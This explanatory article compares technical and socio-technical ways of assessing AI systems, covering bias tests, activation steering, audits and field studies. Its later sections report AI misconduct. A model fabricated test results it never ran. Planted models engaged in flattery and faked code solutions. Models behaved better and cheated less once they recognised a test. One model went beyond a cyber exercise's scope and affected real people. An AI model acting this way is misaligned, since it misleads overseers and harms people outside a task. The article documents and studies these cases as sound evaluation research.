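# Technical and socio-technical assessment of AI systems: why social harms are harder to audit and are often found only after incidents

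## What is the difference between assessing a model and assessing its use in society?

Assessing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out what it does, how well it does it and what harm it may cause. Developers, customers, regulators, journalists and academic researchers all take part, and their methods are either technical or socio-technical. Technical assessment examines a model or an AI system apart from its real users and setting, either by looking at its internal workings or by running it on tests. Socio-technical assessment examines the system together with the people, procedures and institutions that use it or are affected by it.

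Some US courts give judges a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A technical assessor can check how often the score is right and whether its errors fall more heavily on one racial group. But the judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that judges do not follow such recommendations consistently. A developer may promise that certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity below a stated level. If judges depart from the score more often for some defendants than for others, that promise may not hold for the judges' actual decisions. To find out whether defendants are treated fairly, an assessor also has to study the judges.

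Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after the Second World War. The owner of a large coal mine had bought machinery that should have raised output per worker, but labour slowdowns were wiping out the gains. The institute's researchers found that miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug, and that the new machines had broken up these teams and the pride and rivalry that went with them. Inspecting the machinery alone would not have revealed this problem.

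Harms that arise this way, from the interaction between a working system and the people around it, are often said to be discovered only after someone has suffered them. Testing that claim requires defining some terms.

### Basic terms

A model is the trained component, apart from any product or use. In a chatbot, it is the network of numerical weights that turns one piece of text into another. An AI system is the model together with its filters, interface and settings, as offered for use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" in roughly this narrow sense. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly to include procurement, approval processes, staff incentives and political pressures. The broad sense emphasises that harm can come from these surrounding conditions. The narrow sense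 is more useful for comparing kinds of assessment because it lets the surrounding people and institutions be examined separately.

A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool. It is often not the organisation that built the system. The EU AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any person, company or public body using an AI system under its own authority, except people using one for personal, non-professional purposes. The developer usually holds the weights and training records, while the deployer is better placed to see what staff do with the output.

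Weidinger and colleagues define evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact. It can be exploratory, as when a researcher probes a system without a fixed question, or directed. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and compares the result with a standard for what counts as fair or safe enough. That comparison requires a value judgement, as does deciding which risks to test.

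An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone outside the team that built it. Auditors may run evaluations and review documents and governance arrangements. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, so knowing only that a system "passed an audit" tells a reader little.

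A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to harm, such as unequal error rates. A social harm is an adverse effect of an AI system's use on people, groups or institutions, such as lost benefits or worsened mental health. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to explain why hazard and harm need separate names. After the hurricane, attention focused on the broken levee, and the response was a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people, and a better levee fixes neither. By the same reasoning, developers could keep removing hazards from a model without reducing the number of people harmed. This analogy shows that reducing hazards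 can be insufficient, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

An incident is a recorded event in which the use of an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Detection lag is the time between the first harm and its recognition by someone able to act on it. The ability to act matters because people can know about a risk that their organisation does not address. Kroll and colleagues recall that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people in the scattered teams at NASA and its contractors already knew that a rubber seal could fail in the way it did. From this and other disasters, they conclude that the risks were often well known beforehand and that organisations did not act on them.

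### Three kinds of access

What an assessor can discover depends on what the developer or deployer lets them see. Casper and colleagues sort access into kinds:

- Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- White-box access opens up the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes an input. It also lets the auditor train the model further.
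- Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, deployment records and the developer's own test results.

Partial views of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, go by the name of grey-box access.

White-box access allows much stronger technical tests than black-box access, but a model's weights contain no information about who uses the system or what happens to them afterwards. An auditor needs at least deployment records to find that out, and Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who lack them cannot make a practical assessment of broader effects on society. Even these records can be incomplete. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, may know things about how colleagues treat a score that nobody has written down.

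"Technical assessment" therefore covers two quite different activities. The table sets both beside assessment in use, with the court risk score as the example.

| | Reading internals | Testing outputs in isolation | Assessing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Technical | Technical | Socio-technical |
| What the assessor studies | Weights and activations | Responses to chosen inputs | The system together with its users, procedures and institutions |
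| Access | White-box | Black-box is enough | Outside-the-box, plus contact with users and affected people |
| Question about the risk score | Which facts about a defendant push the score up? | Does the score err more often for one group? | Whom do judges detain after reading the score? |
| Left open | How often the score is wrong | What judges do with it | Which part of the arrangement caused the result |

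### Safety as a property of the whole system

The case for assessing use draws heavily on safety engineering, which developed in response to accidents in fields such as aviation and chemical manufacturing. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016), a standard work in the field, offers techniques for making large sociotechnical systems safer. An early chapter distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, from safety, the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable loss. For example, a chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe.

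The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft, shows that a system can fail even when its parts meet their requirements. During the descent, the landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated those signals as a sign that the craft had touched down, as its specification required, and shut off the descent engines. The craft fell and crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have saved the lander, because both had worked as specified and the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

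People are also components of a system. In the Zeebrugge disaster, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 passengers and crew. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally checked them, had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. Shallow water, the ship's speed and an open car deck without dividing walls also contributed to the capsize. The people who decided on ship design, berths and timetables had each made sensible choices given what they knew, but none could see how those choices would combine.

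Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, describe a component, whether the benchmark tests accuracy, "fairness" or "safety". They consider good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, likewise criticizes the field for mistaking the reliability of models for safety. Dobbe was responding to an international expert report whose contributors had conceded that technical risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

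How people work with a system can also help it succeed. At Duke University Hospital, the Sepsis Watch programme uses machine learning to help clinicians spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of operating the tool and interpreting its output. Chen and Metcalf describe how the tool disrupted workflows and hierarchies, and how staff fixed these problems with new routines of their own. The model's accuracy on a test set would be the same whether or not staff did this work.

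The engineering analogy is weak for general-purpose chatbots because they have hardly any written requirements for a particular use. Investigators can check whether each part of a spacecraft met its requirements, but on Leveson's definition, something without requirements cannot fail. Saying that every component of a chatbot worked as specified therefore mainly suggests that nobody wrote the specification.

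There is also a practical case for focusing on the model. Its supporters, as summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that one intervention during training or before release can reduce risk in every later use, and that some outputs are harmful in themselves. This is persuasive for such outputs, but much less so for a risk score, which helps or harms people only through a judge's decisions.

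### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists are trained to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. This is useful because the same code can then be used in many places. Selbst and colleagues argue that abstraction misleads people who want fair outcomes, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the tools used in them. They identify five ways this happens, which they call traps.

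- The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold, as when a developer vouches for a risk score and leaves out the judge.
- The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another, even when the move is only from one court district to the next.
- The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, which depends on procedure and context and which people go on disputing, so that no formula can settle it.
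- The ripple effect trap is the failure to anticipate how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already there; judges may begin to defer to a score because it looks rigorous.
- The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology.

The formalism trap is the easiest to underrate because a formula looks like progress. US practice on employment discrimination uses the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. If an employer hires 30% of female applicants and 50% of male applicants, the ratio is 0.60. Selbst and colleagues explain that a low ratio only opens the legal inquiry. The employer may reply that the selection test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the applicant may then show that the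 employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Software that computes the ratio covers only the first of these three steps.

To avoid the traps, Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the score and the judge. They accept that an analysis that included every relevant person and institution would lose all the benefits of abstraction.

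### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn these ideas into a framework for evaluating generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The framework has three layers, each of which adds context. Capability evaluation covers the system and its technical parts, including training data and outputs. Human interaction evaluation covers the effects on people who use the system or see its output. Systemic impact evaluation covers the effects on wider structures, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example.

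Assessments at the capability layer measure how often a system produces falsehoods. TruthfulQA, for example, uses open-ended questions to test how often a model gives false answers that it learned from imitating human writing. Other methods check statements automatically against sources such as Wikipedia, or ask human annotators whether a reference supports them, usually without considering how trustworthy the reference is. These methods do not measure whether anyone would be misled. A fabricated video of a cat scuba diving is harmless, but a real photograph attached to a false claim can mislead many people.

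Evaluation at the human interaction layer can test whether people believe an AI system's output. Experimenters ask participants to tell synthetic material from real, or measure whether reading synthetic material shifts their political views. In several of the studies that Weidinger and colleagues review, AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Some findings would be hard to predict from the system alone. For example, labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to trust unlabelled ones. But volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, and a short experiment cannot show the effects of years of use by millions of people. An effect too small to detect in one person's conversations may still matter across a population.

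At the systemic layer, evaluators study how AI affects public knowledge and trust. They can track trust in the media over time, or estimate how much of what people read and watch is false and synthetic. In May 2023, after an AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets wrongly reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test might have rated the image as realistic, but it could not have predicted which newsrooms would repeat the story. Causation is hard to establish at this layer because trust in newspapers changes for many reasons, and observational data seldom isolate the effect of one AI system.

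The systemic layer also differs in timing. Researchers can try to predict and prevent societal harms, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that they can measure these harms only after deployment, because the effects appear only after enough people have used the system for long enough. That evidence comes too late to guide the development of the model that caused the harms.

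## What can be learned by examining the model itself?

A system that nobody uses yet has had no effect on jobs, health or public trust, but its developer can still test the model, inspect its weights and let outsiders do the same. Some of the hazards these tests find have an obvious social meaning, such as a tendency to score men and women differently.

### Swapping the group marker

The simplest bias test needs only black-box access. A tester takes realistic inputs, such as loan applications, and makes copies that differ only in a marker of group membership, for example the word "female" or "male". The tester runs the model on every copy, averages the scores for each group and takes the difference. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use this method as their baseline. In its simplest form, with one copy per group, the bias score is

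$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i^{A}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i^{B})$$

where $x_i^{A}$ is application number $i$ with the marker set to group A, $s$ is the model's score and $n$ is the number of applications.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk, and a tester has three applications. With the marker set to "female", the model returns 0.30, 0.52 and 0.41, an average of 0.41. With "male", it returns 0.34, 0.50 and 0.48, an average of 0.44. The bias score is −0.03, so the model rates the female versions as 3 percentage points less risky on average. This average conceals that the model rated the second application as 2 points riskier with the female marker.

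Three applications prove very little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the model treats both groups alike, and drops it only if the gap between them is larger than chance would readily produce. The threshold for that gap determines how often the auditor will wrongly find a fair model biased. As in court, the presumption determines who has the burden of proof. The accuser has to prove bias unless the law presumes it, in which case the developer has to prove fairness.

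Even with a larger sample, the test may miss gender bias because it changes only one word, and a model can also infer gender from a first name, a job or a turn of phrase. Swapping "female" for "male" may not capture gender at all, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures its concept. Casper and colleagues add that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can train the model to pass them. They also note that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out.

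### Changing the concept inside the model

Cyberey and colleagues alter a concept such as gender in the model's activations instead of in the text. Their method assumes that a language model represents such a concept roughly as a direction in its activation space, so that shifting the activations along that direction makes the rest of the network process the input as "more feminine" or "more masculine".

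The auditor first establishes who will use the model and for what, writes down a requirement, such as that a bank's credit model should ignore gender, and drafts test credit applications to check it. The technical work then has four steps.

1. **Find the direction.** The auditor runs the model on sentences that convey gender to different degrees, some through pronouns and others through stereotyped traits or occupations. A weighted average of the activations, in which sentences with a stronger gender signal count for more, gives a vector $v$ pointing from masculine to feminine.
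2. **Remove it.** The auditor neutralises any explicit gender word in the test application, then subtracts whatever part of the activation still lies along $v$.
3. **Add it back at varying strength.** The strength, $\lambda$, runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.
4. **Measure the change in decisions.** The auditor fits a straight line to the model's outputs against $\lambda$. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. If it is close enough to zero, the model meets the requirement.

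Steps 2 and 3 come down to one equation:

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{v}$ is the gender direction scaled to length one, and $\rho$ is how far $h$ lies along that direction from a neutral reference point. In a toy example, an activation has only two numbers, (0.8, 0.3), where the first represents gender and zero is neutral. Removing gender gives (0, 0.3), and adding it back at a strength of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.3). The second number, which might represent something about income, stays the same.

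Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks. In the judicial task, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death. The only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. In the credit task, the model rated 1,000 applicants from a South German dataset as good or bad risks. In the admissions task, it decided whether a university should admit an applicant, given grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name. The medical task used board exam questions with the patient's gender or ethnicity changed.

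Both methods found little bias on admissions and medicine, where most models showed a gap of under one percentage point between groups. This is a useful control because it shows that steering does not produce signs of bias on every task. The methods gave different results on the other two tasks. The table gives the credit results, where a negative number means the model was less inclined to call women a bad risk.

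| Model | Swapping "female" and "male" | Steering the gender direction | Inserting strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B (adapted for finance) | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

For Llama 3.1, an auditor who only swapped the words would have reported almost no bias. The first column is the gap between two versions of an application, and the second is the change per unit of $\lambda$. Because these units differ slightly, the difference between the columns indicates a hidden dependence but does not give its exact size.

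The last column is a check on whether the hidden dependence is real. A model may react when an auditor tampers with its internals even if no real application could trigger the same reaction. So the researchers went back to ordinary black-box testing, removed the explicit gender words and inserted first names from US birth records. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, Llama's gap grew to −4.26, close to the steering result. The finance model, which had seemed slightly harsher on women in the word swap, turned out to be harsher on men. For Qwen, the three methods roughly agree and reveal no hidden dependence.

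The check also shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the cue. When the researchers widened the set to include every name that is at least 90% male or 90% female, Llama's gap shrank to −1.26. A bank's customers could face a gap of one point or four, depending on what is in their files. Nobody can learn what those files contain by examining the model's weights.

The judicial results are more striking but less reliable. For Saul-7B, a model adapted for legal work, comparing the two dialects gave a gap of about 3 points in conviction rates, whereas steering toward the direction for Black identity gave a sensitivity of almost 20. That figure dropped to under 5 when the researchers derived the race direction from a different set of texts, which they attributed to the two vectors coming from different layers of the network. Black-box testing was even more erratic. Stating the speaker's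 race outright, instead of implying it through dialect, changed the gap from +3 to almost −15. The two steering results, unlike the two black-box results, agreed on which group fared worse. The names check covered only the credit task, so no comparable check confirms the figure of almost 20.

Steering might also change things it shouldn't, such as the weight the model gives to credit history. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the model's output each ordinary variable explained, before and after the intervention. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names, which looks like a more natural test, changed them by up to 0.07.

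All of these models are small, with seven or eight billion weights, which their developers publish for anyone to download. The method does not identify which phrases in an application trigger the effect, and it could miss a concept that no single direction captures. Still, it revealed a socially relevant hazard that the standard test had missed, without involving any loan applicants.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

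Cyberey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but auditors often do not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for that harder task. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it seldom reports when asked. The behaviours include constant flattery, steering conversations toward emotional attachment, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

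The auditor in these experiments was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool was black-box, meaning that a second model wrote a large and varied set of prompts and the agent read the target's responses. The next two best tools worked on the same principle. Tools that read or altered activations ranked below all three. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the more resistant half of the models the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat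 alone. A tool meant to push the target toward honesty cut overall success to 22.3%. With this tool, models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent followed false leads.

In some cases the agent had useful internal evidence but failed to use it. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features found some related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was faking solutions.

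This partly conflicts with the argument of Casper and colleagues that serious audits need white-box access, though an auditor who has the weights can still send prompts and so loses nothing. AuditBench does undermine the assumption that more access leads to more discoveries on its own. Together with the credit study, it suggests that reading internals works best when the auditor already has a specific concept to check, and is weaker as a way of finding out what to check. The result may not last, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026 and a more capable investigator could well make better use of the same tools. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise by themselves, and their main results come from a single underlying model.

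Flattery and attempts to build emotional attachment appeared in the models' ordinary replies, and the agent reliably identified both through chat alone. This detail is encouraging for detecting social harms.

### What outside auditors get to see

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access mostly on technical grounds. With the weights, an auditor can compute, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model toward failure. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Internals can also supply evidence that outputs cannot, for example about sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor could chat with the model as a conservative and as a liberal and find no difference, but this would show only that those particular chats were fine. Showing that the model's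 activations contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it does not pander to users' politics.

Auditors can also learn from a model's documentation and training data. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow part of society, an auditor who knows this can guess which biases to test for. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and sexual material in them, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked.

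Developers object that weights and trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear sites in person.

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading commercial models had, as far as the public knew, black-box access and some limited documentation. By 2026, auditors were receiving more documentation. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff, and ten business days of access through a programming interface with the model's written reasoning visible (METR,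 2026). For the next version, Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on access through the interface and some information from the company (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both assessments before METR signed them off. Both summaries covered how far the models could speed up AI research, not how they affect the people who use them.

### Internals in system cards

Most white-box work on leading models takes place inside the companies that own them, and the public learns of it through system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, so they are one model offered as two AI systems.

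The core of Anthropic's alignment assessment is an automated audit. AI investigators act out about 2,100 scenarios with the model and score its behavior on dozens of traits, from deceiving users to showing warmth. Anthropic also ran a smaller version of the audit with the safeguards on. Some scores became slightly worse, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. This happened because when a safeguard blocks Fable, an older and less well-behaved model can take over the conversation.

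Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool such an audit, and it checks the results against the model's internals. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes in plain English the model's activation at one point in a text. An AI investigator compares these descriptions with what the model wrote and looks for mismatches. In one coding session, the model could not run code but reported test results anyway, writing that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". This suggests that the model represented the report as an invention, whereas someone reading only the output might have taken it for a confused mistake.

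Anthropic drew these cases mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often they occur in ordinary use. The descriptions are also generated by another trained network, so they are evidence about the model's state rather than a direct record of it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment.

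### When a model recognises a test

Examining a model's internals can reveal evaluation awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in what the model writes or only in its activations. It affects the value of technical assessment as a whole, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look better behaved than it is.

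In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, published in *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and sometimes told the researchers so. Testers at least know about a model's suspicion when it tells them. But in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model did not always put this awareness into words.

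The card for Mythos 5.1 includes an example from a test that directly concerns social harm. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a simulated user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing the user toward a therapist and other people. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points the descriptions of the model's activations called the exchange something like a scoring exercise, and one read "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model may well treat a real dependent user just as carefully, but this test cannot establish that it would.

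Measured signs of evaluation awareness have become more common in Anthropic's recent models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's investigators scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for internal signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. A score of 6 or more means that the signs connect to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, against 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The post criticises Mythos 5.2's card for giving hardly any estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

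A small outside experiment gives some idea of how much a model's awareness of being tested could affect its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, with and without a line at the top stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, measured the effect in one environment and calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests that models can recognise as tests will understate how often the newest models cheat.

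OpenAI's models raise the same problem. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43% because the procedures differed. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

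White-box methods offer a possible remedy. If researchers can locate the model's representation of "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether behaviour gets worse, much as Cyberey and colleagues removed the representation of gender and checked how credit decisions changed. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes such experiments. They are only as reliable as the researchers' understanding of the representation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

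### The case for testing the model first

People who favour technical assessment know that it leaves things out, but argue that it can do several things that no study of use can. Cen and Alur argue for black-box testing in particular. When a tester sends an input and gets a bad output, the system is certainly at fault, whereas a bad outcome in a hospital or a court may have many causes. The same test works on any model, whatever its internal design, so a regulator or a customer can compare rival products and repeat the test whenever a developer changes something. Black-box testing also takes few enough resources to run continually. Testers can use it to examine situations that have not arisen yet, including extreme ones that nobody would want to wait for.

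They draw an analogy to cars, which US regulators check against emissions and safety standards. Buyers can compare fuel economy across makes because every manufacturer reports the same measure. These figures are useful even though they don't describe how people drive.

The argument for examining a model before release is strongest where harm would be irreversible, because waiting to learn from an incident would be unacceptable. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released Fable with safeguards against that use. Earlier, in the spring, tests had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for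 defensive work.

But testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. As models become able to act on the outside world, whether technical assessment comes before anyone is hurt depends on how well testers contain the models.

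Cen and Alur themselves accept that black-box audits cannot show what a developer intended or whether it follows good practice, and that they may not supply what an injured person needs to seek redress in court. Access to the model's weights does not fill these gaps. Technical testing also misses some faults in a model because they cause failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

Even a perfect technical test would find hazards, not harms. The credit study established that Llama 3.1's ratings depend on gender, but not that any bank uses the model, that loan officers follow its ratings, or that anyone paid more for a loan. AuditBench's agent could detect that a model encourages emotional attachment, but the experiment had no users whose attachment could be measured. Anthropic faced this limit when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A version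 of the model without its usual refusals scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

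## How is an AI system assessed in the setting where it is used?

Assessing a system in use means studying real people instead of simulated ones: its users, the staff who act on its output, and others who are affected by it without using it. The assessor has less control over what happens than in a simulation.

Some researchers approximate real use without recruiting participants by setting up fake accounts, called sock puppets, and recording what a platform shows them. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from 2015, in which researchers used a tool called AdFisher to test Google's advertising system. Accounts registered as male received more ads for high-paying jobs. The fake users all behaved identically, so their behaviour could not explain the difference. This method can show what a platform delivers but not how people react to it. *The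 DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, contrasts it with crowdsourced audits, which rely on human participants.

### An experiment with swapped advertisements

Lam and colleagues want audits to cover both the system and its users. They define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a user audit. In the algorithm audit, the auditor varies the system's inputs and observes its outputs. In the user audit, the auditor varies what the system shows people and observes how they respond.

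The researchers tried this on targeted advertising. Advertising companies collect large amounts of personal data on the premise that people respond better to ads chosen for them. The researchers wanted to know how far that is true, and how people's responses change when the ads do.

The researchers recruited US adults who used the Chrome browser on a laptop or desktop computer. Of the 5,600 people who filled in a screening survey, 402 set up the researchers' browser extension and 244 completed the study. During the first week, the extension only recorded the ads that appeared. In the second week, it replaced each person's ads with ads collected from a randomly assigned partner. The replacement ads were realistic because they had all been shown to a real person.

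After each week, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the ads interested them and how well the ads represented them. Clicks would have been a poor measure because the 244 participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 ads. Average interest fell from 3.89 for people's own ads in the first week to 2.74 for the swapped ads in the second, and the average rating for feeling represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Targeting made a clear difference, although even people's own ads scored close to neutral.

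Both surveys also included individual ads from the partner's collection, so the researchers could compare ratings of such ads before and after a week of exposure. Interest in them rose by an average of 16.9%, while interest in people's own ads fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues conclude that participants had begun to acclimate to the new ads, and that some of targeting's success may come from repeated exposure rather than a good match. An audit of the advertising system alone would have missed this, because the change was in the users.

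The evidence for acclimation is weaker than the evidence that targeting works. When the researchers put all the ratings of individual ads into one statistical model, the week of the study had a significant effect on whether people recognised an ad, but not on interest or feeling represented. This result does not confirm acclimation, but the model could have missed real acclimation because it had no term to let ratings of own and partner's ads move in opposite directions. The study also had no group that kept its own ads for both weeks, so it could not show whether ratings drift when people answer the same survey twice. Such drift seems somewhat less likely because it should also have affected interest in people's own ads, which barely moved.

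The experiment also had practical limitations. The extension did not work on phones, where participants presumably kept seeing their usual ads. Lam and colleagues think this made them underestimate acclimation, but warn that the effect might level off or reverse after more than two weeks. Participants' memories were also unreliable. In the first week, they claimed to recognise about 21% of the ads they had not seen, and in the second week about 27%.

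Interest fell by 0.93 points among men but by 1.34 among women, and it fell more among Black participants than white ones. People poorly served by generic advertising may benefit more from personalisation, which would complicate the case for abolishing targeting. Only 30 participants were Black, so a larger study would need to test this.

Experiments like this only suit products that an auditor can safely alter from the outside. As Lam and colleagues point out, the journalists who audited a risk score used in bail and sentencing could not have asked judges to rule on real defendants using different algorithms. Companies can experiment on their own users much more cheaply through A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. But the company decides what counts as success, and it usually wants to know which version performs better, not whether either does harm.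 Lam and colleagues suggest that platforms could run studies designed by outside auditors, though they acknowledge that other auditors see such arrangements as a threat to impartiality.

### Field tests with set tasks

In a field test, evaluators give people a task and an AI application and record what happens. This is useful for comparing how applications behave with ordinary users, who phrase requests in their own way and have their own reasons for asking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme around this idea. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot.

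In the pilot's three tasks, testers used a chatbot to learn about a television series without being told the ending, plan a meal around dietary needs, or plan a trip. Each task was a harmless proxy for a more serious risk. For example, spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and invented travel facts stood in for confident falsehoods in general.

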